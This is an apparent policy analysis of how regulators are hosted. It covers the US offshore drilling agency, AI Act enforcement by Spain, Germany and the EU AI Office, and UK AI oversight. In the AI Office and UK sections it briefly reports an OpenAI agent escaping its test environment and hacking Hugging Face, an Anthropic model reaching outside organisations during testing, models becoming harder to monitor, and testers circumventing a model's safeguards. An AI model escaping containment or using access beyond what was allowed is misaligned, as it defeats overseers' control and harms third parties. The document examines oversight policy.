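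The result also applies to fewer host agencies than it might seem. Carrigan counts an agency as mixed only if it does something besides regulate, such as collecting revenue or running services, so a telecom regulator that takes on data protection is still a pure regulator. Singapore's IMDA is mixed because it must also help its industry grow, and South Korea's privacy commission is mixed because it funds research on using data.

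### Was royalty collection to blame?

MMS both collected royalties and regulated offshore safety, but Carrigan doubts that collecting royalties made it a lax safety regulator. The two divisions already worked far apart, with the revenue division mainly in an office near Denver and the offshore division mainly in New Orleans and along the Gulf coast. In 2008, 56% of the agency's accounting and budget staff were in Colorado and 0.4% were in Louisiana, compared with 5% and 69% of its engineers and investigators.

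The divisions were so separate that they had trouble working together. When a company's oil volumes did not match the offshore division's measurements, the company had to file a correction. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that the offshore staff did not pass these corrections to the royalty staff, who therefore could not check that the company had paid the right amount. Inspectors who put revenue first would probably have passed them on. When Salazar broke up the agency, his department moved the revenue division out "largely intact" by October 2010, but it needed another year to separate leasing from safety.

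The revenue division was also the one that Congress kept criticising. From 1986 to 2009 the GAO wrote 34 reports mainly about royalties and seven mainly about offshore energy. This suggests that MMS did not simply neglect safety in order to collect money, since an agency with that priority would probably have been better at collecting it.

Critics also pointed to a law that let MMS keep part of the rent from leases, which seemed to reward it for helping the industry. Carrigan replies that the money came only from leases that were not yet producing, so approving more wells would not have increased it. Congress also fixed the amount in advance.

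MMS therefore already had separate offices and staff, the usual remedy for conflicting duties. It also had the drawback that Carrigan and Poole describe, less sharing between the offices. It can be hard to tell from an organisation chart whether one of an agency's jobs influences another.

Carrigan's budget figures suggest another way royalty collection could have harmed safety. From 1983 to 1997 the revenue division grew from 466 to 691 staff, while the offshore division shrank from almost 1,100 to 853. Funding for the safety programme fell by 24% after inflation. Until 1997, each extra dollar for revenue was associated with about two dollars less for offshore work, though this estimate is rough because it rests on only 27 years of data. Carrigan takes this as a sign that the divisions competed for money instead of conspiring to raise it. But Congress could see the missing royalties in dollars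 and paid to fix the problem, and a shared budget may have made it easier to take that money from offshore work, whose results were harder to see. A data protection unit inside a larger agency could lose money in the same way, even if no one there meant to neglect it.

### Leasing, safety and the demand for oil

The stronger charge is about leasing and safety, which MMS deliberately kept in one division. Carrigan agrees that this made a conflict possible, and he does not claim that the agency regulated well. After the spill, some of its scientists told reporters that managers had overruled their warnings about environmental risks.

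He argues instead that politics explains why safety would lose such a conflict. In 1995 Congress cut royalties on new deepwater leases in the Gulf, which drew companies into water where neither they nor the regulator had much experience. In 2006 it ordered MMS to offer 8.3 million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year, and most of that area had been closed to drilling. MMS officials testified at 21 congressional hearings that dealt with safety regulation from 1982 to 1993, but at only two from 1994 to 2009. In 1991 Americans who told Gallup they would put the environment before economic growth outnumbered those who would put growth first by almost four to one, but by early 2010 slightly more chose growth. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Barack Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills".

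When a regulator guards against rare disasters, a long period without one is poor evidence of safety. The record seemed to support Obama because offshore drilling spilled about 10,000 barrels from 1992 to 1997, compared with almost 380,000 from 1965 to 1970.

Carrigan concludes that an agency responsible only for safety would have faced the same presidents and Congress, and might have made much the same choices. This is plausible but hard to prove from one agency's history. A separate agency could also have objected publicly to a lease sale, while a joint division, like Singapore's IMDA, can settle such disagreements internally.

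He also argued that separation causes problems of its own. Before 1982, the government had already separated leasing from the supervision of leases, which led to the delays and disputes that MMS was created to end. He warned that the new split could bring them back.

### The separate bureaus and their merger

From 2011, the main job of the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement was to enforce safety and environmental rules. The Interior Department lists stricter well-control rules and mandatory safety management systems among the reforms that followed the spill, and the department now carries out about 12,000 inspections a year. The number of inspections is a measure of activity and does not show whether a blowout has become less likely.

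The bureau's work on oil spills has been weaker. According to GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (2026), its rules for companies' spill response plans date from 1997, before most deepwater drilling. The bureau began to update them soon after it opened, but in May 2026 a proposal that included lessons from the Deepwater Horizon was stalled within the Interior Department. The bureau met its annual target for the most valuable unannounced spill exercises in only one of seven years. Its preparedness checks have declined since 2019, which officials attributed to fewer plans to oversee, different priorities and a staff shortage. Having a single job did not protect the bureau from the staff shortage or from delays higher up in the department.

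The split had narrowed the bureau's job without making the bureau independent, since it stayed in the same department as the leasing bureau. Evidence on independence comes from competition law, where the political scientist Mattia Guidi found that the more independent enforcement authorities in European countries investigate and sanction more. This supports keeping regulators at a distance from politicians, though the governments that grant independence may also be the ones that want firm enforcement.

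In July 2026 the Interior Department recombined leasing and safety. Its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, says that having two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems and made coordination more burdensome, much as Carrigan had warned. Royalty collection stays separate, so the department has kept apart two jobs that Carrigan thought did each other little harm, while combining leasing and safety, which had the most reason both to cooperate and to conflict.

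The two sides disagree about the lesson of the 2010 disaster. The order says that reviews traced it mainly to "operational failures by companies and operators". NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, a statement by an environmental group, replies that the independent commission on the spill found dangerous conflicts of interest in having one agency handle both leasing and safety. Both can be right, because a regulator is supposed to catch companies' failures. Northey and Stevenson (2026) report in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* that senior Democrats in Congress have asked the GAO to investigate whether the merger removes the "firewall" between the two jobs.

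The merged agency's first months also bear on Carrigan's argument about politics. The Interior Department promised "No Regulatory Rollbacks" on its web page about the merger, *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*. On 3 August, less than four weeks after the order, the department proposed changes to the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. Anchondo (2026), in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*, reports that this was the Trump administration's second attempt to roll back safety requirements there. The first came while safety still had its own bureau, so having a separate bureau had not stopped the administration from attempting a rollback.

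The order leaves much of the new structure undecided. The agency's director has nine months to set clear lines of authority for safety enforcement, and must report by July 2027 on what the agency has done to expand and modernise inspections.

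## The EU AI Act: Spain's new agency, Germany's telecom regulator and the Commission's AI Office

In July 2026, while the US Interior Department was putting leasing and safety back together, EU countries were still settling who would enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The 2024 Act bans some uses of AI, such as manipulating people by exploiting their weaknesses, and requires that users be told when they are talking to a chatbot. It sets heavier duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products.

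The Act leaves governments largely free to choose their regulators, and between them they have used most of the arrangements they used for data protection. Spain created an agency, Germany used its telecom and energy regulator, and several countries gave at least part of the work to their DPAs. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models itself.

### Who checks what

Every member state must name a notifying authority, which approves the independent bodies that assess high-risk systems before they go on sale. It must also name a market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market and can demand documents, evaluate a system and impose fines. Only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, calls this split between national and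 EU enforcement a hybrid model.

The arrangement avoids the problem that the GDPR created in Dublin, because no country leads the cases against the big model developers just for hosting their European headquarters. For other AI systems, however, national authorities have a weaker common body than DPAs do. The European Data Protection Board can overrule a national authority, while the AI Board, where each member state has one seat, only advises and coordinates. Marcelin cites researchers who warn that enforcement could be uneven.

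Enforcement started on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that three bodies share enforcement of the bans and the rules on chatbots. The AI Office covers systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and those built into very large platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, and national authorities cover the rest. The AI Office therefore oversees ChatGPT, while Spain oversees a chatbot that a small Spanish company builds on OpenAI's model.

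A company that breaks one of the Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, and other breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3%, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The national authorities have not yet begun their largest job, enforcing the duties for high-risk systems, because those duties do not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems inside regulated products.

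The Act requires much less independence of national authorities than EU law requires of DPAs. The authorities must act "independently, impartially and without bias" and have adequate money, staff and infrastructure. The Act does not give their leaders minimum terms or protection from removal, and it does not bar ministers from instructing them. The exception is high-risk AI in policing, border control, the courts and elections, for which a government must choose either its DPA or another authority that meets the conditions EU law sets for DPAs that supervise the police.

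The Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and does not require it to have any independence of its own. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, but commissioners are politicians, and the AI Office works for them.

### Two counts of national choices

Governments had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and most were late. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) surveyed official websites, draft laws and press reports up to 23 July that year. Thirteen of the 27 member states had announced nothing, and 21 had not sent a bill to parliament. Most of the 14 with known plans relied on bodies that already enforced other laws.

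Five countries (Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, Poland and Spain) planned to use new bodies or ones with no earlier regulatory duties. Only Poland and Spain planned an agency for AI alone, and Germany planned to put its new body inside an existing regulator. Two of the 14 plans were uncertain, because Bulgaria's came from a minor party and Germany's came from an unofficial document written before the 2025 election.

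Progress was slow after the deadline. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered 8 of the 27 countries, according to Marcelin. By 1 September, Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, had mapped arrangements in 30 countries: the EU's members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Twenty of them, about two thirds, spread the work over existing regulators, such as DPAs, financial supervisors and telecom regulators, with one authority coordinating. Eight had a "centralised" model, and Bulgaria and Iceland had not settled on one.

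A reader could easily take "centralised" to mean a separate AI regulator. Cabas Arráiz uses it for any country that has created or empowered one main body, and that body is usually an old one:

| Country counted as centralised | Main body | Original job |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | AESIA | None, since it is a new agency for AI |
| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur | Telecom and energy regulation |
| Austria | RTR | Telecom and broadcasting regulation |
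| Belgium | BIPT | Telecom and postal regulation |
| Netherlands | AP | Data protection |

The other three are Estonia, Luxembourg and Malta. Poland, which had planned a dedicated body in 2025, is not among the eight. Pinto asked whether a body was new, while Cabas Arráiz asked whether one body leads, so the two studies don't show a trend. Ireland is listed as having a new body in the first count and as spreading the work in the second, and both can be true. Standalone AI regulators are rare in Europe on either count.

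### Spain's agency

In August 2023, before the EU had finished negotiating the Act, the Spanish government approved the statute of the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), based in the Galician city of A Coruña. AESIA supervises only AI, but it belongs to the digital ministry, whose secretary of state for digitalisation and AI chairs it. Its degree of independence is closer to that of the service Ukraine closed in 2014 than to that of Ireland's commission.

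AESIA has been able to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025, according to El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026). But Spain's AI governance bill was still before parliament in June 2026. The bill worried the head of the data protection authority, who said society must be vigilant, according to ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026).

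Much of AESIA's visible work has been advice. In September 2026 it received officials from Poland and Lithuania who wanted to learn from its experience of applying the Act, according to esRadio's *La Aesia recibe en La Coruña a delegaciones de Polonia y Lituania* (2026). Spain had started early, so it had experience to share that countries that missed the deadline lacked. This advisory work reveals little about how the agency would treat a large company that broke the rules. AESIA's director told the news agency Europa Press that month that AI is not out of control but needs more transparency and responsibility.

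Meanwhile, the data protection authority, the AEPD, announced on 23 September that it had already sent a formal warning to a company that might introduce an AI tool to screen and assess CVs (*La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA*, AEPD, 2026). Such tools are high-risk under the AI Act, but the duties for them are more than a year away, while the GDPR already applies. An existing office also acted before the new specialist in California and Nigeria, but in Spain the difference in timing is mostly due to which law is in force.

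### Germany's regulator and the dispute over DPAs

Germany gave the job to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates energy, telecoms, post and railways. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, took up the bill for a vote on 11 June 2026, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The law took effect on 29 July, almost a year after the EU's deadline and four days before enforcement began. The agency is now the market surveillance authority and the central complaints office, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*.

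Schäfer writes in *Bundesnetzagentur*, a report for a German computing site, that the law also requires the agency to promote AI innovation. This makes it a mixed agency in Carrigan's sense, like Singapore's IMDA. The German duty may involve little more than guidance for small companies. If so, the agency's roles as regulator and promoter would seldom conflict.

Germany's dispute was over who would supervise the most sensitive systems. The previous government had already planned to give most of the supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur. The digital ministry's draft went further and proposed that an "Independent AI Market Surveillance Chamber" inside the agency oversee high-risk systems instead of the DPAs. The DPAs of the German states protested jointly, and their spokeswoman, the Berlin commissioner Meike Kamp, called the bill a "massive weakening of fundamental rights", heise online's *AI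 regulation* reported.

The draft explained that the government wanted to remove barriers to innovation, and that "data protection authorities focus primarily on the protection of fundamental rights". Pinto reads this as a possible sign that some governments distrust DPAs in this role. The explanation is unusually frank about why a legislature might prefer one host to another. A host brings its priorities as well as its staff and offices, and the ministry did not want the DPAs' priorities applied to AI.

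The DPAs also argued that Germany had no choice. They read the Act as making DPAs the supervisors of sensitive systems, with its reference to other authorities applying only to countries with unusual arrangements. But the Act lets any member state choose another authority that meets the same conditions. Those conditions are strict. The chamber would need the kind of independence that DPAs have, inside an agency whose other units have no such protection. If the agency's president controlled the chamber's staff or money, the arrangement would look much like the Austrian authority that the Court of Justice ruled against in 2012.

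Their practical objection is stronger. The DPAs stay responsible for the personal data that high-risk systems use, so a company with such a system will have two supervisors. In October 2026, Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, written by privacy consultants, argued that the DPAs usually matter more to companies using AI than the Bundesnetzagentur does.

Business groups made the opposite point about complexity. Verena Pausder, who chairs the German Startup Association, wanted one strong, central authority and objected to 17 DPAs debating an unnecessarily complicated solution. Germany has a DPA in each state as well as a federal one, so choosing the DPAs would have meant giving AI oversight to many offices. A country with one DPA would not face this problem, and Germany could have avoided it by choosing the federal commissioner alone. The commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider,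 did not join the states' protest.

### The case for DPAs

The European Data Protection Board had recommended in a July 2024 statement, summarised by Pinto, that member states make DPAs their market surveillance authorities for high-risk systems and their single point of contact. It cited the DPAs' independence, experience with related questions, and legal and technical skills, and argued that using the same authorities for AI and personal data would make enforcement more consistent. The Board consists of DPAs, so it was recommending a larger role for its own members. France's and Poland's authorities also backed the idea publicly.

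Governments followed the advice in part. Of the 14 countries with known plans in July 2025, nine made their DPA a market surveillance authority, but only one made it the point of contact. The Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and Poland left theirs out entirely, in Poland's case against the DPA's wishes.

France announced its plan soon afterwards and gave its DPA 15 areas of AI use, in a system with 17 market surveillance authorities. Pinto describes the French authority as keeping an open dialogue with business and the German one as demanding about risks to rights. If governments give new powers to the regulators that are friendlier to business, a DPA that wants to grow has a reason to be friendly. Two countries are too few to establish that pattern, and the best evidence for it is the German ministry's own explanation.

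Joanna Mazur of the University of Warsaw, Claudio Novelli and Z. Choińska tested the Board's case against enforcement data from across the EU. They set out how the Act involves DPAs, measured how active DPAs had already been on AI, and proposed how to use DPAs. *What should be the role of DPAs*, Mazur's report on the work for a privacy journal, concludes that DPAs are well suited to overseeing high-risk systems. Most have already applied data protection law to automated decision-making, such as software deciding who gets a loan.

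That finding answers a standard objection to add-on regulators, that the host does not know the new field. Most DPAs evidently do know the field when it comes to systems that judge individuals. But the finding does not show whether DPAs are better hosts than telecom or product safety regulators, because it covers only cases that DPAs handled. Experience with loan decisions also helps little with an AI component in a lift or a medical device, where the main danger is physical injury.

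Most European DPAs already say they have too few staff, and experience does not solve that problem. A government that follows the Board's advice without giving its DPA a larger budget would probably get slower decisions on both data protection and AI.

Independence is the strongest argument for giving AI oversight to DPAs. The GDPR protects their leaders and budgets, while the AI Act gives other market surveillance authorities no comparable protection. A government that chooses an agency under a ministry can therefore influence AI enforcement in ways that would be illegal in data protection. Spain could have avoided that by choosing the AEPD, its DPA, but this would have given a busy authority another large job.

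### Inside the AI Office

The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, and draws its staff from there. In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

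The total overstates its strength as a regulator, because the office also supports research and helps European companies adopt AI. One of its units is called "Excellence in AI and Robotics". The two units that deal with compliance and with the risks of the most advanced models had 71 people in total when enforcement began, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis. Seventy-one is about a quarter of the staff of Ireland's DPC and the same number the FTC requested for privacy.

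Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for strict enforcement, judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office has also had trouble filling senior posts. When it had just over 125 staff, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that it had attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute but had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office and can alert it to risks.

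The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act and expanded the AI Office's responsibilities. The office now has exclusive authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and it has the full powers of a market surveillance authority over them. National authorities still oversee some systems regardless of who made the model, including those in medical devices, machinery and critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Shumaker's summary, *EU AI Act*.

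The amendments therefore moved work from national regulators to the Commission, which had proposed the change in November 2025. According to the European Parliament's summary, they also oblige the Commission to give the AI Office adequate staff and money. The Commission's leaders still decide how to divide staff between the office and the rest of the institution, as the leaders of any larger host do for the units inside it.

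### Who directs it

Commission officials staff the AI Office, and a commissioner presents its enforcement decisions to the public. A member state that organised its DPA this way would break EU law, as Austria did.

The European Data Protection Supervisor judges the AI systems that the Commission itself uses, so the usual worry about an office judging its own institution does not apply to the AI Office. The remaining worry is about the Commission's other aims. It wants European companies to adopt AI faster, and it is seeking an international AI agreement that needs American support. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a Financial Times report that Brussels renewed this effort in November, hoping that the midterm elections had weakened President Trump. In the same months, the Commission must decide whether to investigate two leading American companies.

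A separate EU agency could leave diplomatic considerations to others. But the Commission has enforced competition law for decades with the same mixture of politicians and officials, and has imposed fines in the billions on American technology companies. Nobody has pointed to an AI case it dropped or delayed for diplomatic reasons, and there is little evidence from its first months of enforcement that diplomacy affects its decisions.

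### First use of the powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered security, safety and copyright, with extra questions for makers of models that pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

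The AI Office acted much sooner than the new regulators in Singapore and California. The comparison somewhat overstates its speed, because a letter with questions is a much smaller step than a penalty, and the rules for general-purpose models had already applied for a year. Still, a unit inside an existing institution could prepare without waiting for an office or a board.

Its hardest case came from two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to a Euronews report relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In November the Office asked how many incidents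 there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

That questioning shows how much the office depends on what developers tell it. An open letter from Pour Demain, two other groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers made the same point in November. The Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, a weakness shared by the FTC's first order against Facebook. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

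On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could start that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only the requests to the companies and said the Commission was assessing their replies.

The Act exempts research. Both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers have argued that the Act does not cover them. The Commission could answer that a company that lets a model escape has failed to assess its risks properly, whatever the model was doing at the time. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office has no authority over such escapes, and it would need new legislation rather than more staff to gain it.

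## United Kingdom: existing regulators and the call for a separate AI one

Britain left the EU before the AI Act existed, so it could design its own oversight of AI. Successive governments have relied on existing regulators and funded an institute that tests the most advanced models but has no power over the companies that build them. In November 2026 a committee of members of parliament (MPs) asked for a separate regulator that could stop a model's release.

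### Five principles and £10 million

In a March 2023 white paper on AI, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and obtain redress. Under this approach, the financial regulator deals with banks' use of AI, the medicines regulator with AI in medical devices, and the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority, with AI that uses personal data. The principles had no legal force, so a busy regulator could put them aside. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reviewed the policy a year later in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024).

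In February 2024 the government offered regulators a total of £10 million to build their AI skills, which the committee thought far too little. A small team in the technology department was to watch for gaps. The data protection, competition, telecom and financial regulators also had a joint forum, but it could not give its members orders.

Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* reports that the committee still judged the approach right but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* calls the policy adaptable and grounded in context, but warns that many regulators lack money, powers and technical expertise.

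By September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a dedicated AI bill. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes the law as patchy and confused, with many regulators and nobody coordinating them. The committee also objected that developers can pass legal liability to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to prevent harm. The British approach makes this more likely because its regulators mostly oversee the businesses using AI. If a model gives a bank's customers discriminatory answers, the financial regulator can act against the bank, but no British regulator has the job of checking the model before its release.

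### The AI Security Institute

The government had created a different kind of body to test the models themselves. Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. It was meant to inform policy and supply technical tools for regulation, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. Its researchers ask developers for early access to a model, test whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and try to get round its safeguards. They can tell the developer what they find, but the developer decides what to do about it.

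The institute is large for a testing body. It started with £100 million, and in 2025 it reported a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That was more people than the EU's AI Office had in its closest equivalent units when enforcement began. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government announced an extra £120 million, 12 times what it had offered regulators in total in 2024.

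*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. That count comes from the government's own annual report and does not include how many of the flaws the developers fixed. Several other countries' institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, the institute's free testing software, and ten countries have set up similar bodies, which is further evidence of its standing. In a House of Lords exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister confirmed that the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and a peer noted that it had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards.

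Access to models has been the institute's weak point from the start. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 MPs found some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley summit. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, but British officials had no legal means of restoring it sooner.

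The institute has no formal independence either. It describes itself as a directorate of the technology department, so ministers can change its direction at will. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told MPs that the new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, Kyle had earlier told technology executives that a forthcoming AI bill would make the institute an arm's-length body, which would have given it more distance from ministers. The government never brought the bill to parliament.

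The institute also depends on the companies it tests, which creates a constant risk of capture. It has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, and a new government laboratory for AI and biosecurity will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no sign that this has softened the institute's findings. On 29 November it told the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control it, and that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

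### Ten gaps

Ministers had declined more than once to give the institute legal powers. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Narayan, the AI minister, gave much the same answer in April 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

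The escape of OpenAI's agents that July made this answer harder to defend. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. The same day it put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned the institute and senior officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

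Five weeks later came the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee has 11 members from three parties. It praises the institute but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the company and the government disagree about safety. It lists ten gaps, which fall into four groups:

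| What Britain lacks | Gaps on the committee's list |
|---|---|
| A standard to judge by | Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds |
| Reliable information | Legal power to access models; independent checks of safety claims; safety evidence before release; mandatory incident reports; protection for whistleblowers |
| Power to intervene | Controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models; power to restrict or halt deployment; safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
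| Remedies after harm | Liability and redress |

Half the gaps concern information. Parliament could close several of them without creating a regulator, for example by giving the institute a right of access and requiring developers to report incidents to it. But someone would still have to act when a developer refused to comply, and the institute has no enforcement staff or power to fine.

The missing standard may be the hardest to supply. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. An official who blocks a model needs a threshold to cite, or the developer will argue in court that the decision was arbitrary. Korea's Supreme Court struck down the WeMakePrice fine as disproportionate even though the law on leaks was fairly detailed. The committee wants the government,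 answering to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, which would leave a British AI regulator with less discretion than a data protection authority has.

The committee does not expect one measure to be enough, so besides specific rules for known risks it proposes a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

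### Why separate the regulator from the testers

The committee wants a regulator that can pause or ban a model, and it wants that regulator to be separate from the institute. It attributes the institute's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and says the government must protect both.

Cooperation is the stronger reason for separation. A developer can benefit from letting outside experts in, because they may find a flaw that it can repair before release. If the same experts could block the release, the developer's lawyers would have more say over what they saw. British aviation is divided in a similar way. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed without assigning blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority licenses airlines and can ground them. Separation also protects the testing, since a body that has cleared a model may be slow to admit a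 flaw it missed. As for talent, researchers who join the institute to study new models might leave if they had to spend their time on casework and appeals.

A regulator separate from the institute would still need its results. If the institute shared everything, developers would have nearly as much reason to be guarded as they would with a single body. If it shared nothing, the regulator would have to repeat the tests or decide without the results. The American offshore drilling agency had a similar problem, on a smaller scale, between two of its own divisions. Parliament could require the institute to report only dangers above a set level, but someone would still have to define that level.

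### The case against a new regulator

Cost is the weakest objection to a separate AI regulator. Ireland's Data Protection Commission spends about €100,000 a year per employee. At twice that rate, to allow for the salaries of AI specialists, a regulator with 160 staff would cost about £28 million a year. That is less than a quarter of the extra money for the institute in the October Budget, though the Budget sum may cover several years.

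The shortage of specialists is a bigger problem than the money. The institute already pays less than private companies do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to do more to support Britain's private testing firms, but they warn against overstretching its technical staff. A regulator hiring people with the same skills could weaken the institute it was supposed to leave intact. Hyman and Kovacic's criteria for assigning duties include this kind of harm to neighbouring agencies.

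Delay matters more for AI than it did for data protection. California's privacy agency took more than four years to impose its first penalty under the state's main privacy law. An AI regulator that took as long would miss several generations of frontier models. Parliament could shorten the wait by temporarily giving the new powers to an existing regulator, as the US Congress did when it had the FTC enforce securities law until a new commission was ready. One option is the competition authority, which already investigates large technology companies.

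The duplication argument depends on how widely the law applies. A regulator for all AI would overlap with the financial, medical and data protection regulators, and companies would answer to two bodies, as they do in Germany. A regulator for the developers of the most advanced models would overlap much less, since existing regulators mostly do not do that job.

Ministers also worry about growth. In a June 2026 Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer who wanted to give the five principles legal force replied that the country could not have growth and public trust without rules. The peer quoted a finding by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, that the government's approach is "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". The business committee similarly argues that people will not use AI widely until they trust it. Even if both are right, the proposed regulator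 might not raise trust.

The most serious objection is that developers would share less with the government if it could punish them. This is plausible, and keeping the regulator separate from the institute would reduce the risk but not remove it. But developers have not fully cooperated under the existing arrangement either. Some withheld models in 2024, when nobody in Britain could penalise them, and in 2026 they came under pressure from Washington, which good relations with the British government could not prevent. A legal right of access would have forced the companies to choose between obeying a British statute and a White House request, and some might have delayed their British launch.

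Britain's reach is also limited. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models. A ban could stop a model's sale in Britain but not its training or use elsewhere. Bans would have little effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The institute found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A British ban on a closed model for its hacking ability might therefore hold back that ability for only about half a year.

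### International principles before a British bill

The government has not ruled out a separate AI regulator. In September, Narayan (2026) told the business committee that ministers were examining how existing institutions needed to respond and were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The delay is partly due to disagreement within the government. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

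Burnham has concentrated on an international agreement. According to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, he told the United Nations in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, hours after President Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". At the time, Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration on keeping AI under human control (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*).

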